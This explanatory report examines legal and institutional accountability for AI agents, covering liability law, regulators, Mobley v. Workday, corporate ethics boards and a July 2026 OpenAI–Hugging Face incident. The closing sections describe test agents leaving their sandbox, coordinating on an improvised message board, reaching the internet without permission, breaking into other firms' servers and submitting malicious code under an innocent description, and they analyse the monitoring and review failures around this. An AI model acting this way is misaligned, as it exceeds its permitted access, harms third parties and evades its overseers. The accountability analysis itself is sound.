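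The directive applies mainly to those who make, import or substantially modify a product. A hospital that carelessly uses a diagnostic system that has no defect would normally face a claim under national negligence law, where the patient has to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europeans therefore have more help when suing over a defective product than when suing over a bad decision to use a product.

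### The UK regulator's answer

Regulators can demand explanations before anyone has proved harm in court. On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that it had made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that some agents had allegedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels or reached other organisations' systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had already stated in a January report on agents that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate.

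UK data protection law is well suited to holding organisations answerable because it places the burden of proof on them. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* explains that accountability under this law means organisations are responsible for complying and must be able to demonstrate that they comply. A company that kept no record of what its agent did with customers' data may be in breach for that reason alone. The regulator is, in Bovens's terms, a forum with the power to question, judge and punish.

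So far the ICO has mostly asked questions. In *AI agents*, a commentary on the announcement, Neely (2026) stresses that it concerned enquiries and commitments, and included no penalties or findings that anyone had broken the law. After two years of scrutiny, ten large developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to, and the ICO is monitoring whether they follow through. An eleventh, xAI, is under formal investigation over its Grok chatbot. The ICO also concedes that developers' current training practices make it hard for them to comply with the law, and it has raised the problem with the government.

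It is less clear which company must answer for which part of an agent's conduct. Data protection law gives the main duties to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer to a "processor" acting on its behalf. These roles are hard to assign when an agent built on one company's model, sold by a second and used by a third chooses for itself which files to open. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a document in which the ICO asked companies how they handle this and other problems. The document is not binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

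### Where the law needs a guilty mind

Criminal law fits autonomous agents less well, because most serious crimes require intention, knowledge or recklessness. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by criminal means. It hires people through an online labour platform and gives each a harmless-looking part of the job. The workers don't know they are taking part in a crime, the user didn't ask for one, and the developer didn't foresee it. The agent has no legal personality and no mind that a court could find guilty.

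The hiring part of the story is already possible. Krook describes a website called RentAHuman, where an AI agent advertised for somebody to hand its user a cold Pepsi outside a building in Barcelona. Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who was arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of a British royal palace after telling a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot encouraged him, and the sentencing judge found that this was part of the reason for the crime. Krook thinks a human who wrote the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge did not focus on whether the chatbot's maker was liable.

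Krook would close the gap with new offences. Users and hired workers would be strictly liable for commonly known risks, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. Knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards would be a separate crime, and developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public. The proposal would ensure that there is someone to prosecute, but it might be unfair to the workers, who could be convicted for running an errand. By proposing new offences, Krook also concedes that existing criminal law may leave nobody to convict, although civil claims for compensation might still succeed.

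### Proving fault when the evidence is scattered

A civil claimant who has found a defendant must usually still prove carelessness. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) consider the suggestion that the law should treat an AI agent like an employee or a machine, so that its owner answers for it. They reply that legal responsibility for agents and machines has never been absolute, since it depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the owner took. They also doubt the comparison with employees, because an AI agent is less predictable and, when asked to explain a decision, may give a plausible account that need not reflect the real cause.

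A firm that uses an agent may have been unaware of the risk without being careless. Its supplier may have kept a known weakness confidential or not known of it, or the risk may have arisen only when the firm combined products from several suppliers. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the firm that uses the agent and give developers and intermediaries a share according to what they knew, controlled and could have prevented. This seems fairer than placing the whole burden on one company, but it requires a court or regulator to find out what each company knew, which is the information claimants find hardest to get.

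Contracts are a further obstacle. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Such terms can discourage a customer from suing even where a court might refuse to enforce them. They don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as someone a chatbot falsely calls a criminal, and the EU's directive forbids makers from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people. But a small deployer that has accepted a developer's terms may have to pay a victim and be unable to recover the money from the developer.

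### *Mobley v. Workday*

The longest-running test of these questions is a lawsuit over job applications, which Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, filed against the software company Workday in 2023. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), his central claim is that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds. Employers used the software to screen applicants, and Workday was not the prospective employer for the jobs Mobley sought.

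This allowed each side of the supply chain to treat the other as responsible. According to Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi's *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), Workday argued that it only provided software, while employers assumed that it was handling compliance. In 2024 the federal judge, Rita Lin, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the older legal sense of someone they had delegated part of their hiring to. Lin saw no basis in discrimination law for treating delegation to software differently from delegation to a person. She did not decide whether the software had discriminated, but her ruling meant that a vendor could not avoid the case merely because its customers did the hiring.

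Workday has contested the case at each stage. In June 2026, the court refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this argument "odd" coming from a Californian company and said it could expose Workday to the laws of all fifty states and of other countries.

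The next dispute is whether applicants can sue together. The age discrimination claim is a collective action of about 15,000 people, and in November 2026 Workday asked the court to split it into individual suits. Mills dates the hearing to 9 March 2027. Bias would be much harder to prove in individual suits. An applicant usually knows only that they were rejected, and one rejection is weak evidence of bias. Bias in screening software shows up in the pattern of thousands of decisions, and few people could afford the lawyers and statisticians needed to establish that pattern on their own. More than three years after Mobley sued, the case has not reached trial.

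### The states' suits against OpenAI

State governments can afford such cases more easily and can often demand documents before they sue. Several US states have sued OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Private plaintiffs have also sued the company over alleged harms.

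The states' allegations are unproven, but their focus on OpenAI's safety claims avoids part of the difficulty a bereaved family would face. The family may have to show that particular replies contributed to a death that had other possible causes. A claim that OpenAI misled the public depends more on what the company said and knew, which its own documents can help to show. A state could therefore win without anyone establishing why the model replied to a particular child as it did.

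The travel firm's customer would need even less evidence, since an email confirming the wrong cancellation would probably be enough to win a refund, as Moffatt's screenshot was. The firm would find it harder to recover the money from its vendor or the model's developer. It would have to show whether the mistake came from the model, the vendor's instructions or its own decision to let the agent act without approval, and the other two companies would hold much of the evidence. In civil cases like these, the law has largely settled that someone can be sued, but whether the claimant can prove anything still depends on who kept records and who can be made to hand them over.

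## The dispute over whether companies can govern themselves

People usually sue after they have suffered harm, and the case may take years, as *Mobley v. Workday* has. Supporters of self-governance want someone inside the company to catch problems before it releases a product. Critics think the boards and codes that companies set up for this purpose mostly create the appearance of accountability and help companies avoid being held accountable.

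Supporters of self-governance mainly ask whether a board or a code makes a harmful product less likely, while critics also ask whether it makes the company accountable to anyone. A committee that privately persuades a company to delay a dangerous release does some good, even though nobody outside the company gets an explanation.

### Knowledge, timing and speed

One argument for self-governance is that insiders know more about their systems than regulators do. The engineers who build a booking agent may notice that it confuses surnames long before a regulator hears about it. Insiders can also act earlier. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the decision to release a model as one of the most important points for intervention, because the company can still decide not to release it if it cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

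A company can change its own rules as soon as its managers agree. Changing the law takes longer, as the EU showed when it postponed duties under the AI Act and abandoned the AI Liability Directive.

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar who is otherwise critical of corporate ethics work, accepts part of this argument. In an essay for the collection *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, McNealy and colleagues, 2021), Bietti writes that self-regulation can be welcome where a public agency is unlikely to be effective and a company's own rules would bring real improvements. In the United States, for example, constitutional protection of free speech limits what the government can do about social media posts.

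But an engineer's knowledge only helps if somebody with authority listens when a launch is due. An ethics board is one way to make that more likely. Schuett and colleagues discuss how to design one that lowers the risk of accidents and misuse. They focus on the developers of the most advanced AI, and on threats to people's lives and safety more than on financial losses like Moffatt's.

### Five choices in designing a board

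A company first has to decide what the board is for. Schuett and colleagues suggest six possible tasks, any of which could go wrong.

| Task | How it could lower risk | How it could fail or backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Advising the directors | Part-time directors, who rely on managers for information, get a second opinion on research plans, investors and partnerships | Directors who care mostly about profit or prestige can ignore the advice |
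| Overseeing releases | The board can press for a gradual release or for controls on who may use a model | Members may lack the expertise, money or authority to stop a release |
| Supporting risk assessments | Members can point out missing dangers or commission an outside audit | Other teams may check less thoroughly because they rely on the board |
| Reviewing risk management | The board can find procedures that look good on paper and fail in practice | The work takes time and expertise that most members don't have |
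| Interpreting the company's principles | A ruling can turn a vague phrase into a decision about a particular project | The rulings change little if the principles exist mainly for publicity |
| Hearing from whistleblowers | An engineer whose boss wants to release a flawed model has somebody to tell | Employees may not trust the board, and a badly handled case can make things worse |

Most of these failures would leave the company about as safe as before. But support for risk assessments could make it less safe if each team expects another to catch its mistakes. Srinivasan and colleagues saw something similar in teams of AI agents, in which no agent looked after the finished program. Schuett and colleagues think a company can limit the problem by making clear what the board will and won't check.

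The board's legal structure affects how independent it can be. An internal board consists of employees, who know whom to ask and how the company works. However, senior managers can disband it when they like, and members who object to a profitable product have little protection if managers resent it. An external board is a separate legal body that has a contract with the company. The contract can make the board's decisions binding, and a single board could serve several companies and build up expertise. But outsiders take longer to find out what is going on, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to make such a strong commitment.

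Meta's Oversight Board is an elaborate version of the external form. A trust funds a separate company, which holds the board members' contracts. The trustees manage the company and appoint the members. This puts some distance between Meta and the people who judge its decisions, although Meta appoints the trustees and pays money into the trust.

The choice of members can decide whether an ethics board survives, as Google found in 2019 when its employees petitioned against an adviser it had just appointed. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee appoint the first members. They would prefer the board to choose later members itself, because a company that fills every vacancy can gradually change the board's direction. They would also protect members from being removed for the substance of their decisions.

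Time also limits what ethics boards can do. None of the external boards that Schuett and colleagues discuss seemed to require full-time work, and the one at Axon, which makes police equipment, had only two official meetings a year. A board that meets twice a year can comment on a company's strategy, but it can hardly keep up with an agent whose maker updates it every few weeks.

A board's decision-making rules can determine whether it ever acts. If it needs a very large majority, or if too many members must be present for a vote, it will tend to do nothing. If only the company can call an extra meeting, the board may be unable to respond to an emergency.

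A company must also decide whether the board's decisions will be binding. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's. Even with such a board, the most a company risks legally by defying it is a claim for breach of contract. Boards without binding powers have to rely on publicity, the threat of resignation, and support from employees or shareholders.

The remaining choice is how to provide the board with money and information. A company that pays its board directly can use the money as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect arrangements, such as Meta's funding of the trust several years in advance. Good information is harder to secure. An external board knows only what is public and what the company chooses to share, and the company can omit information, send it late or bury it in long documents. Members can get to know trusted employees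 and compare what they hear with auditors' reports, but they may never see the minutes of a directors' meeting.

Schuett and colleagues reason about these effects and give examples, but they don't measure whether one design has prevented more harm than another. Their claims are also modest. They think most boards support or duplicate work that others in the company already do, and that an extra safeguard is worth having when the stakes are high.

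They expect independence and binding powers to make a board more effective, but they also expect companies to resist both. If they are right, companies will tend to set up the boards least able to restrain them, which is awkward for supporters of self-governance.

### Ethics washing

Critics doubt that this tendency is an accident. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argues that much of the debate about ethics in technology offers an easy alternative to government regulation. Wagner describes a conference where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company was acting. DeepMind was then facing a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. The speaker blamed the British government for this.

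Wagner finds a similar problem in public bodies. In 2018 the European Commission planned to base ethical guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asks why the Commission didn't simply call on people to apply those rights to digital technology. Presenting a right as an ethical guideline can weaken the right, because nobody can go to court over a guideline. Wagner also worries about "ethics shopping", a term critics use for choosing the most convenient of many ethical frameworks.

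Wagner doesn't reject ethical frameworks altogether, but sets minimum conditions for taking one seriously:

- It involves everyone with a stake in the technology, early and regularly.
- It provides for independent oversight from outside.
- It makes clear how and why people reached their decisions.
- It has a stable list of standards and can justify the choice of them.
- It doesn't replace fundamental rights or human rights.
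- It explains how its commitments relate to the law and what happens if the two conflict.

A well-designed external board could meet most of these conditions, but an employee committee that publishes nothing would fail at least those on oversight and openness.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) gives a more philosophical account of what is wrong with ethics washing, and the 2021 essay develops it. Bietti starts from the premise that ethical work a company commissions, pays for and keeps in-house will mainly serve that company. When IBM announced in June 2020 that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software, Bietti attributed the decision to political pressure after George Floyd's death, not to IBM's internal ethics process.

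Ethical inquiry also loses much of its value if the employer sets its limits. An in-house ethicist may be free to say that a facial recognition system is less accurate for Black people and needs fixing, but not to ask whether the police should use it at all. Bietti thinks it is more useful to ask whether the people who do this work are allowed to challenge what their employer wants, and unhelpful to question their motives, which are often good.

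Even ethical work that does some good can make the public think a company has dealt with a problem. Bietti thought Facebook's Oversight Board, now Meta's, might make decisions about users' posts more transparent, but would also draw attention away from the algorithms that choose what people see and help shield the company from courts and legislators. The shielding is difficult to prove, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the board.

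Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) is blunter. It asserts that technology companies typically hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project, while refusing any change that would slow development or reduce profits. This is largely a claim about motives, which outsiders can seldom check. Wagner's conditions are more useful for judging a particular board, since people can find out whether it has independent oversight and publishes its reasons.

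### What medicine has that AI development lacks

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reports that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and that many of these were close to the classic principles of medical ethics, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. Mittelstadt argues that these initiatives borrowed the principles without most of what makes them work in medicine.

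Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's best interests. AI companies and their employees owe such duties mainly to shareholders. If the maker of a booking agent can cut its customers' costs by removing the clerk's approval, no professional duty requires its engineers to put the traveller first.

Medicine has also had a long time to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847, when it was mostly about professional conduct, and now gives detailed guidance on many practices and technologies. Nazi atrocities led to the Nuremberg Code on human experiments in 1947, and abuses in the Tuskegee syphilis study contributed to new research rules in the United States in the 1970s. Codes for software engineers are short and general by comparison. They are also harder to write, because a doctor can often see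 what a treatment did to a patient, while a developer may never learn whom a system harmed.

Doctors have ethics committees, licensing schemes and hospital policies that turn principles into practice. An AI developer told that a system must be "fair" may have to decide alone what that means. People can sincerely disagree about fairness, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to prefer the cheapest interpretation.

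The difference in sanctions is just as large. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise. The main professional bodies in computing, the ACM and the IEEE, can expel a member, but the member usually doesn't need a licence to work and can keep the same job.

Mittelstadt admits that medical ethics has not been an unqualified success, and long-standing codes did not prevent all negligence or abuse. The comparison with medicine still weakens the case for relying on codes alone, because medicine does not govern itself entirely. Doctors judge other doctors, but courts and regulators back up that system.

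Mittelstadt's proposals would bring the regulation of AI closer to that of medicine. They include licences for developers of high-risk systems, independent audits, and more attention to the ethics of whole businesses. The law has since changed in some places. The EU's AI Act, for instance, puts duties on companies, but it doesn't make AI development a licensed profession. So an engineer who ignores a code of ethics still has much less to fear from fellow professionals than a doctor does.

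### The charge that principles are useless

Mittelstadt regards shared principles as insufficient. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, thinks they are useless and even dangerous.

Munn first complains that the principles are so vague that a company can interpret them however it likes. The oil and gas industry, for example, promotes its use of AI in the name of sustainability, a principle few people would argue against. A principle about a product also does little to change the company that makes it. Munn describes an industry that has a record of sexism and racism and recruits engineers whose degrees taught them little about ethics. Finally, a company that breaks its principles suffers no penalty. Google's 2019 council, for instance, would have had no power to veto a project.

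Munn calls the principles dangerous because they use up money and expertise. Munn would rather see people work on the wider injustices that AI can worsen, or on narrower tasks such as documenting where training data came from and auditing systems at each stage of development. Fines, lawsuits and bans would back up this work.

The claim about wasted resources is the weakest part of the argument. Munn gives no figures for it, and a company that abandoned its code might not spend the savings on audits. A better code could also be less vague. It could require a company to name the person who lets an agent delete customer records, to publish how often the agent makes mistakes, and to explain how it weighed accuracy against privacy. Anyone could then check whether the company had complied. The code could also require the audits and documentation that Munn prefers.

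The lack of penalties is harder to fix from inside, since the company that writes the penalty also decides whether to impose it. A company could make its promises legally binding, so that customers could sue if it broke them. But then a court would enforce them, and the company would no longer be governing itself.

### A forum that the company appoints, pays and informs

These criticisms share a structural argument. In Bovens's terms, a company that sets up an ethics board is the actor, but it also controls much of the forum that is supposed to question and judge it. The company appoints the members or the people who appoint them, usually provides the money, and supplies most of the information.

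A company's control over its ethics board weakens accountability at several points. A board that depends on the company for information may be unable to tell whether the answers to its questions are complete. Members may judge the company gently because it appoints and pays them, or because it chose people who already agreed with it. The company is unlikely to face consequences if it can overrule the board, ignore it or close it down.

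This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose the company that makes the travel firm's booking agent has an internal ethics board, and the company's customers want the agent to cancel bookings without approval. The product team tells the board that mistakes are rare but doesn't mention that most involve shared surnames, because nobody on the team thinks it important. The board asks for a warning in the manual, and the company adds one. A traveller whose booking is wrongly cancelled still has no better claim to an explanation than before.

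The argument has less force against a board that chooses its own members, receives its money years in advance, can question staff directly and publishes its findings. Each of these rights reduces the company's control, but the company grants them and may decline to renew them when the contract ends. Such a board could come close to being a real forum for the period and topics its contract covers.

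### The comparison with audit committees

Supporters of ethics boards can reply that the structural argument would also count against audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts and auditors. The company pays these directors, and they depend on its managers and staff for much of what they know, yet few people conclude that companies should do without audit committees. A committee with incomplete information can still ask awkward questions, and managers who expect those questions may prepare more honest figures.

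An ethics board might do some good in the same way. The product team might examine wrongly cancelled holidays more carefully if it knew the board would ask every month about the ten worst mistakes. A board can therefore be useful without being fully independent, so critics can't show that it is worthless just by pointing out that the company appoints and pays it.

The analogy with audit committees gives less support to the view that a board can manage alone, because those committees have a good deal of law behind them. US law, for example, requires a listed company's audit committee to consist of independent directors and to have funds for its own advisers. Outside auditors examine the same accounts, regulators can punish a company that falsifies them, and investors can sue. Most ethics boards have nothing comparable. Outside pressure may largely explain whatever good audit committees do.

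Schuett and colleagues could accept this, since they present a board as one mechanism among several. They also suggest that a powerful ethics board would need oversight, perhaps from a central organisation that supervised the ethics boards of many companies.

### The warning against ethics bashing

Bietti criticizes companies but also warns their critics against "ethics bashing," Bietti's term for dismissing ethics itself because companies misuse the word. People who do this treat moral philosophy as a public relations exercise, a rival to politics, or an academic luxury with no bearing on practical problems.

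Some critics say society should leave ethics aside and rely on enforceable law. Bietti replies that people make moral judgements whenever they write, interpret or apply a law. Legislators drafting a liability rule for AI agents, for example, have to decide who ought to bear a loss nobody foresaw, and they can't find the answer in existing law alone. Anyone who calls an ethics board a sham is also making a moral criticism, and needs some idea of what a good board would do.

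Harcourt (2026) raises the related concern in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticism of AI can obscure our own responsibility for the values and behaviour that AI systems embody. For example, a travel firm may be right that its vendor's ethics board is useless, but it still chose to let the AI agent work without a clerk.

Bietti's warning is mainly a reason to judge each board by what it can do and has done, instead of assuming that anything a company calls ethics must be empty. The warning is not a defence of corporate ethics boards, since Bietti also concludes in the 2021 essay that many in-house efforts are largely a façade, and that taking morality seriously requires effective laws and robust outside checks.

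### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on five questions that people can investigate.

| Question | What supporters of self-governance expect | What critics expect |
|---|---|---|
| Can human overseers see an AI system's errors in time? | People who know the system will notice the warning signs | They will see too little, or approve too much without looking |
| Can a board refuse a product that its company wants? | A well-designed board can, by contract or by influence | The company will overrule the board, bypass it or close it |
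| Do codes change what staff and companies do? | Clear rules that managers enforce will change decisions | Staff will carry on as before, especially under commercial pressure |
| Does harm fall when companies adopt boards and codes? | Companies will release fewer dangerous products | Companies will improve their reputations more than their products |
| Can internal measures work without outside force? | Reputation, employees and customers will supply enough pressure for many problems | Companies will keep costly promises only if a court or regulator can make them |

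The answers depend on one another. A board cannot object to a fault that nobody has noticed, and a code may change what engineers write in their reports without making the product safer. Even if supporters were right on all five points, they would have shown only that companies can prevent harm. A company with an excellent safety record could still refuse to explain itself to the few people it harmed.

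## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026: who knew, who investigated and who answered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had built the agents, set their tasks and run them on its own computers, so identifying the responsible company did not require tracing a chain of suppliers. It is much harder to establish who inside OpenAI could have stopped the tests, and who outside it can make the company explain why they continued.

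According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and misused an account at another company. OpenAI describes all this as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to pass a test of hacking ability.

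### Three warnings before the attack

Nearly everything the public knows about who saw what comes from OpenAI. On 26 August it published the technical report and a shorter post for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both refer to employees only by team or role.

The first warning came in late May, when an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that the agents had improvised to exchange notes, and other agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart from one another and off the internet. The team could have asked for the training runs to stop, or made sure that the people in charge of security incidents knew. OpenAI's explanation is that the wider implications weren't yet clear to anyone.

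On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test and found that the agents were using the message board and a route into the network that they shouldn't have had. This was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, because the responders already understood much of the problem. But the on-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop. OpenAI's account of that day doesn't explain the advice. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI gives the general reason that agents can misbehave in ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising this may take specialists from several teams. People who test models for hacking ability also expect some hacking, which may have made the alert look less urgent, though that is a guess.

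The third warning came late on 4 July, when the agents' activity knocked out a piece of shared software. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the software offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses it had found and told the software's maker. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

The leaders responsible for incident response could have kept the tests switched off for longer. OpenAI says that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to those leaders. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. The problem of many hands therefore arose inside a single company within six weeks, because others at OpenAI had the information but the people who most needed it did not.

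By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI detected none of this as it happened. It already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

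That may be true, but an alert had reached people on 27 June and they let the run continue. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts deals with this more directly, as responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests these powers were not clear enough in July.

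The technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the post says they "should have", which is closer to an admission of fault. But the post leaves out the alert of 27 June, so someone who read only the post would learn about the observation in May and the outage in July, but not that on-call staff had advised against stopping the run. Journalists found the alert in the technical report, and Axios made the missed warnings its main story that day in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

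### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know who. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. By then OpenAI's agents were active on OpenAI's internal network, and two days later they gained administrator access to a research cluster there.

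A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July.

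OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened, before any regulator is known to have asked and whether or not state law required it. In the OpenClaw case, by contrast, nobody could identify the agent's operator. OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its role secret for long anyway, because Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to it. Linking the break-in to OpenAI also depended on the victim having technical skill and good records. A small business might never have learned whose agents had broken in.

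OpenAI explained little at first. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes a round table on 23 July at which the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still under way. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive wanted OpenAI to disclose more. The public did not learn about the May and June warnings until a month later.

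### The outside review

OpenAI also invited an outside review, led by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their 91-page report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the review. Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. Their set of transcripts, the records of what each agent did and how it reasoned, grew from about 285 to about 1,300. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

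OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the observation in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

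None of the seven questions was about what OpenAI's employees did. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. The alert of 27 June fell within the period, but the reviewers had no mandate to ask why the on-call staff let the run continue. Bovens defines accountability as requiring an actor to explain its own conduct. METR's review is valuable research into an accident, but it falls short as an exercise in accountability because it examined the agents, which can't owe anyone an explanation, rather than the company.

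METR also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. So the sequence of warnings, which matters most for judging the company, is known only from OpenAI's account.

Other terms gave OpenAI some control over what METR could publish. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR could quote no more than thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. The reviewers couldn't run the model mainly responsible for the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

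METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It says these concerns affected some of its drafting and editing choices, although it stands by its conclusions. Critics of ethics boards similarly argue that members whom a company appoints and pays have a reason for restraint. METR's reviewers received no fee, but the prospect of future access still gave them one.

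The reviewers also had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the reviewers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Other copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR reports that its AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent-looking description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no specific case of the model lying, but could not rule it out.

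Three people could not have done the work in six days without AI readers. But more time, a larger team or using another company's model for part of the reading would have made the findings easier to trust. METR has asked for better terms than it had here. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

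### The forums OpenAI has faced

In Bovens's terms the actor is OpenAI, and several forums have some claim to an explanation. They have very different powers.

| Forum | How it can get answers | Has it examined OpenAI's own decisions? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own records, and what OpenAI shares | Its chief executive has called for more openness | Complain publicly, stop doing business with OpenAI or sue |
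| Press and public | By asking | Mainly through what OpenAI has published | Damage OpenAI's reputation |
| METR and Redwood Research | Access on terms agreed with OpenAI | No, the agreed scope excluded them | Publish findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | From inside the organisation | OpenAI says the committee oversaw its review | Depends on its formal powers |
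| State attorneys general | By subpoena | Investigations have begun | Sue, if they think OpenAI broke the law |

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit in OpenAI's corporate structure. In July OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review. The technical report ends by stating that the investigation and remedies went through the company's safety governance processes and describing the committee's purpose. That passage doesn't mention any questions the committee asked or conclusions it reached. Readers of the report cannot tell whether the committee questioned managers closely about 27 June.

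State attorneys general have gone furthest in demanding answers. In August several of them demanded in a joint letter that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show that it could run them safely. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena and accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight". OpenAI's report, published two days later, gives a different and in some ways more troubling account, in which oversight produced a warning but no one stopped the run in response.

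Alabama is relying on consumer protection law, including its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. That law is an indirect way to deal with one company's agents breaking into another company's servers, because the state has to show some wrong to consumers. But the investigation can examine more of OpenAI than METR could. The Attorney General's subpoena defines "OpenAI" to include the OpenAI Foundation, employees and board members, so the state may be able to obtain records of what the Safety and Security Committee knew and asked.

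California opened its own investigation in September, then subpoenaed OpenAI about the security and risks of its models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models don't carry out cyberattacks, including during testing (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). That would make it hard for a company to argue that its normal duties don't cover an experimental model it never meant to release.

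Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that Delaware had also served an investigative subpoena, a year after its Department of Justice approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. Members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Duball also mentions press reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. These are all demands for information, not findings that OpenAI broke the law.

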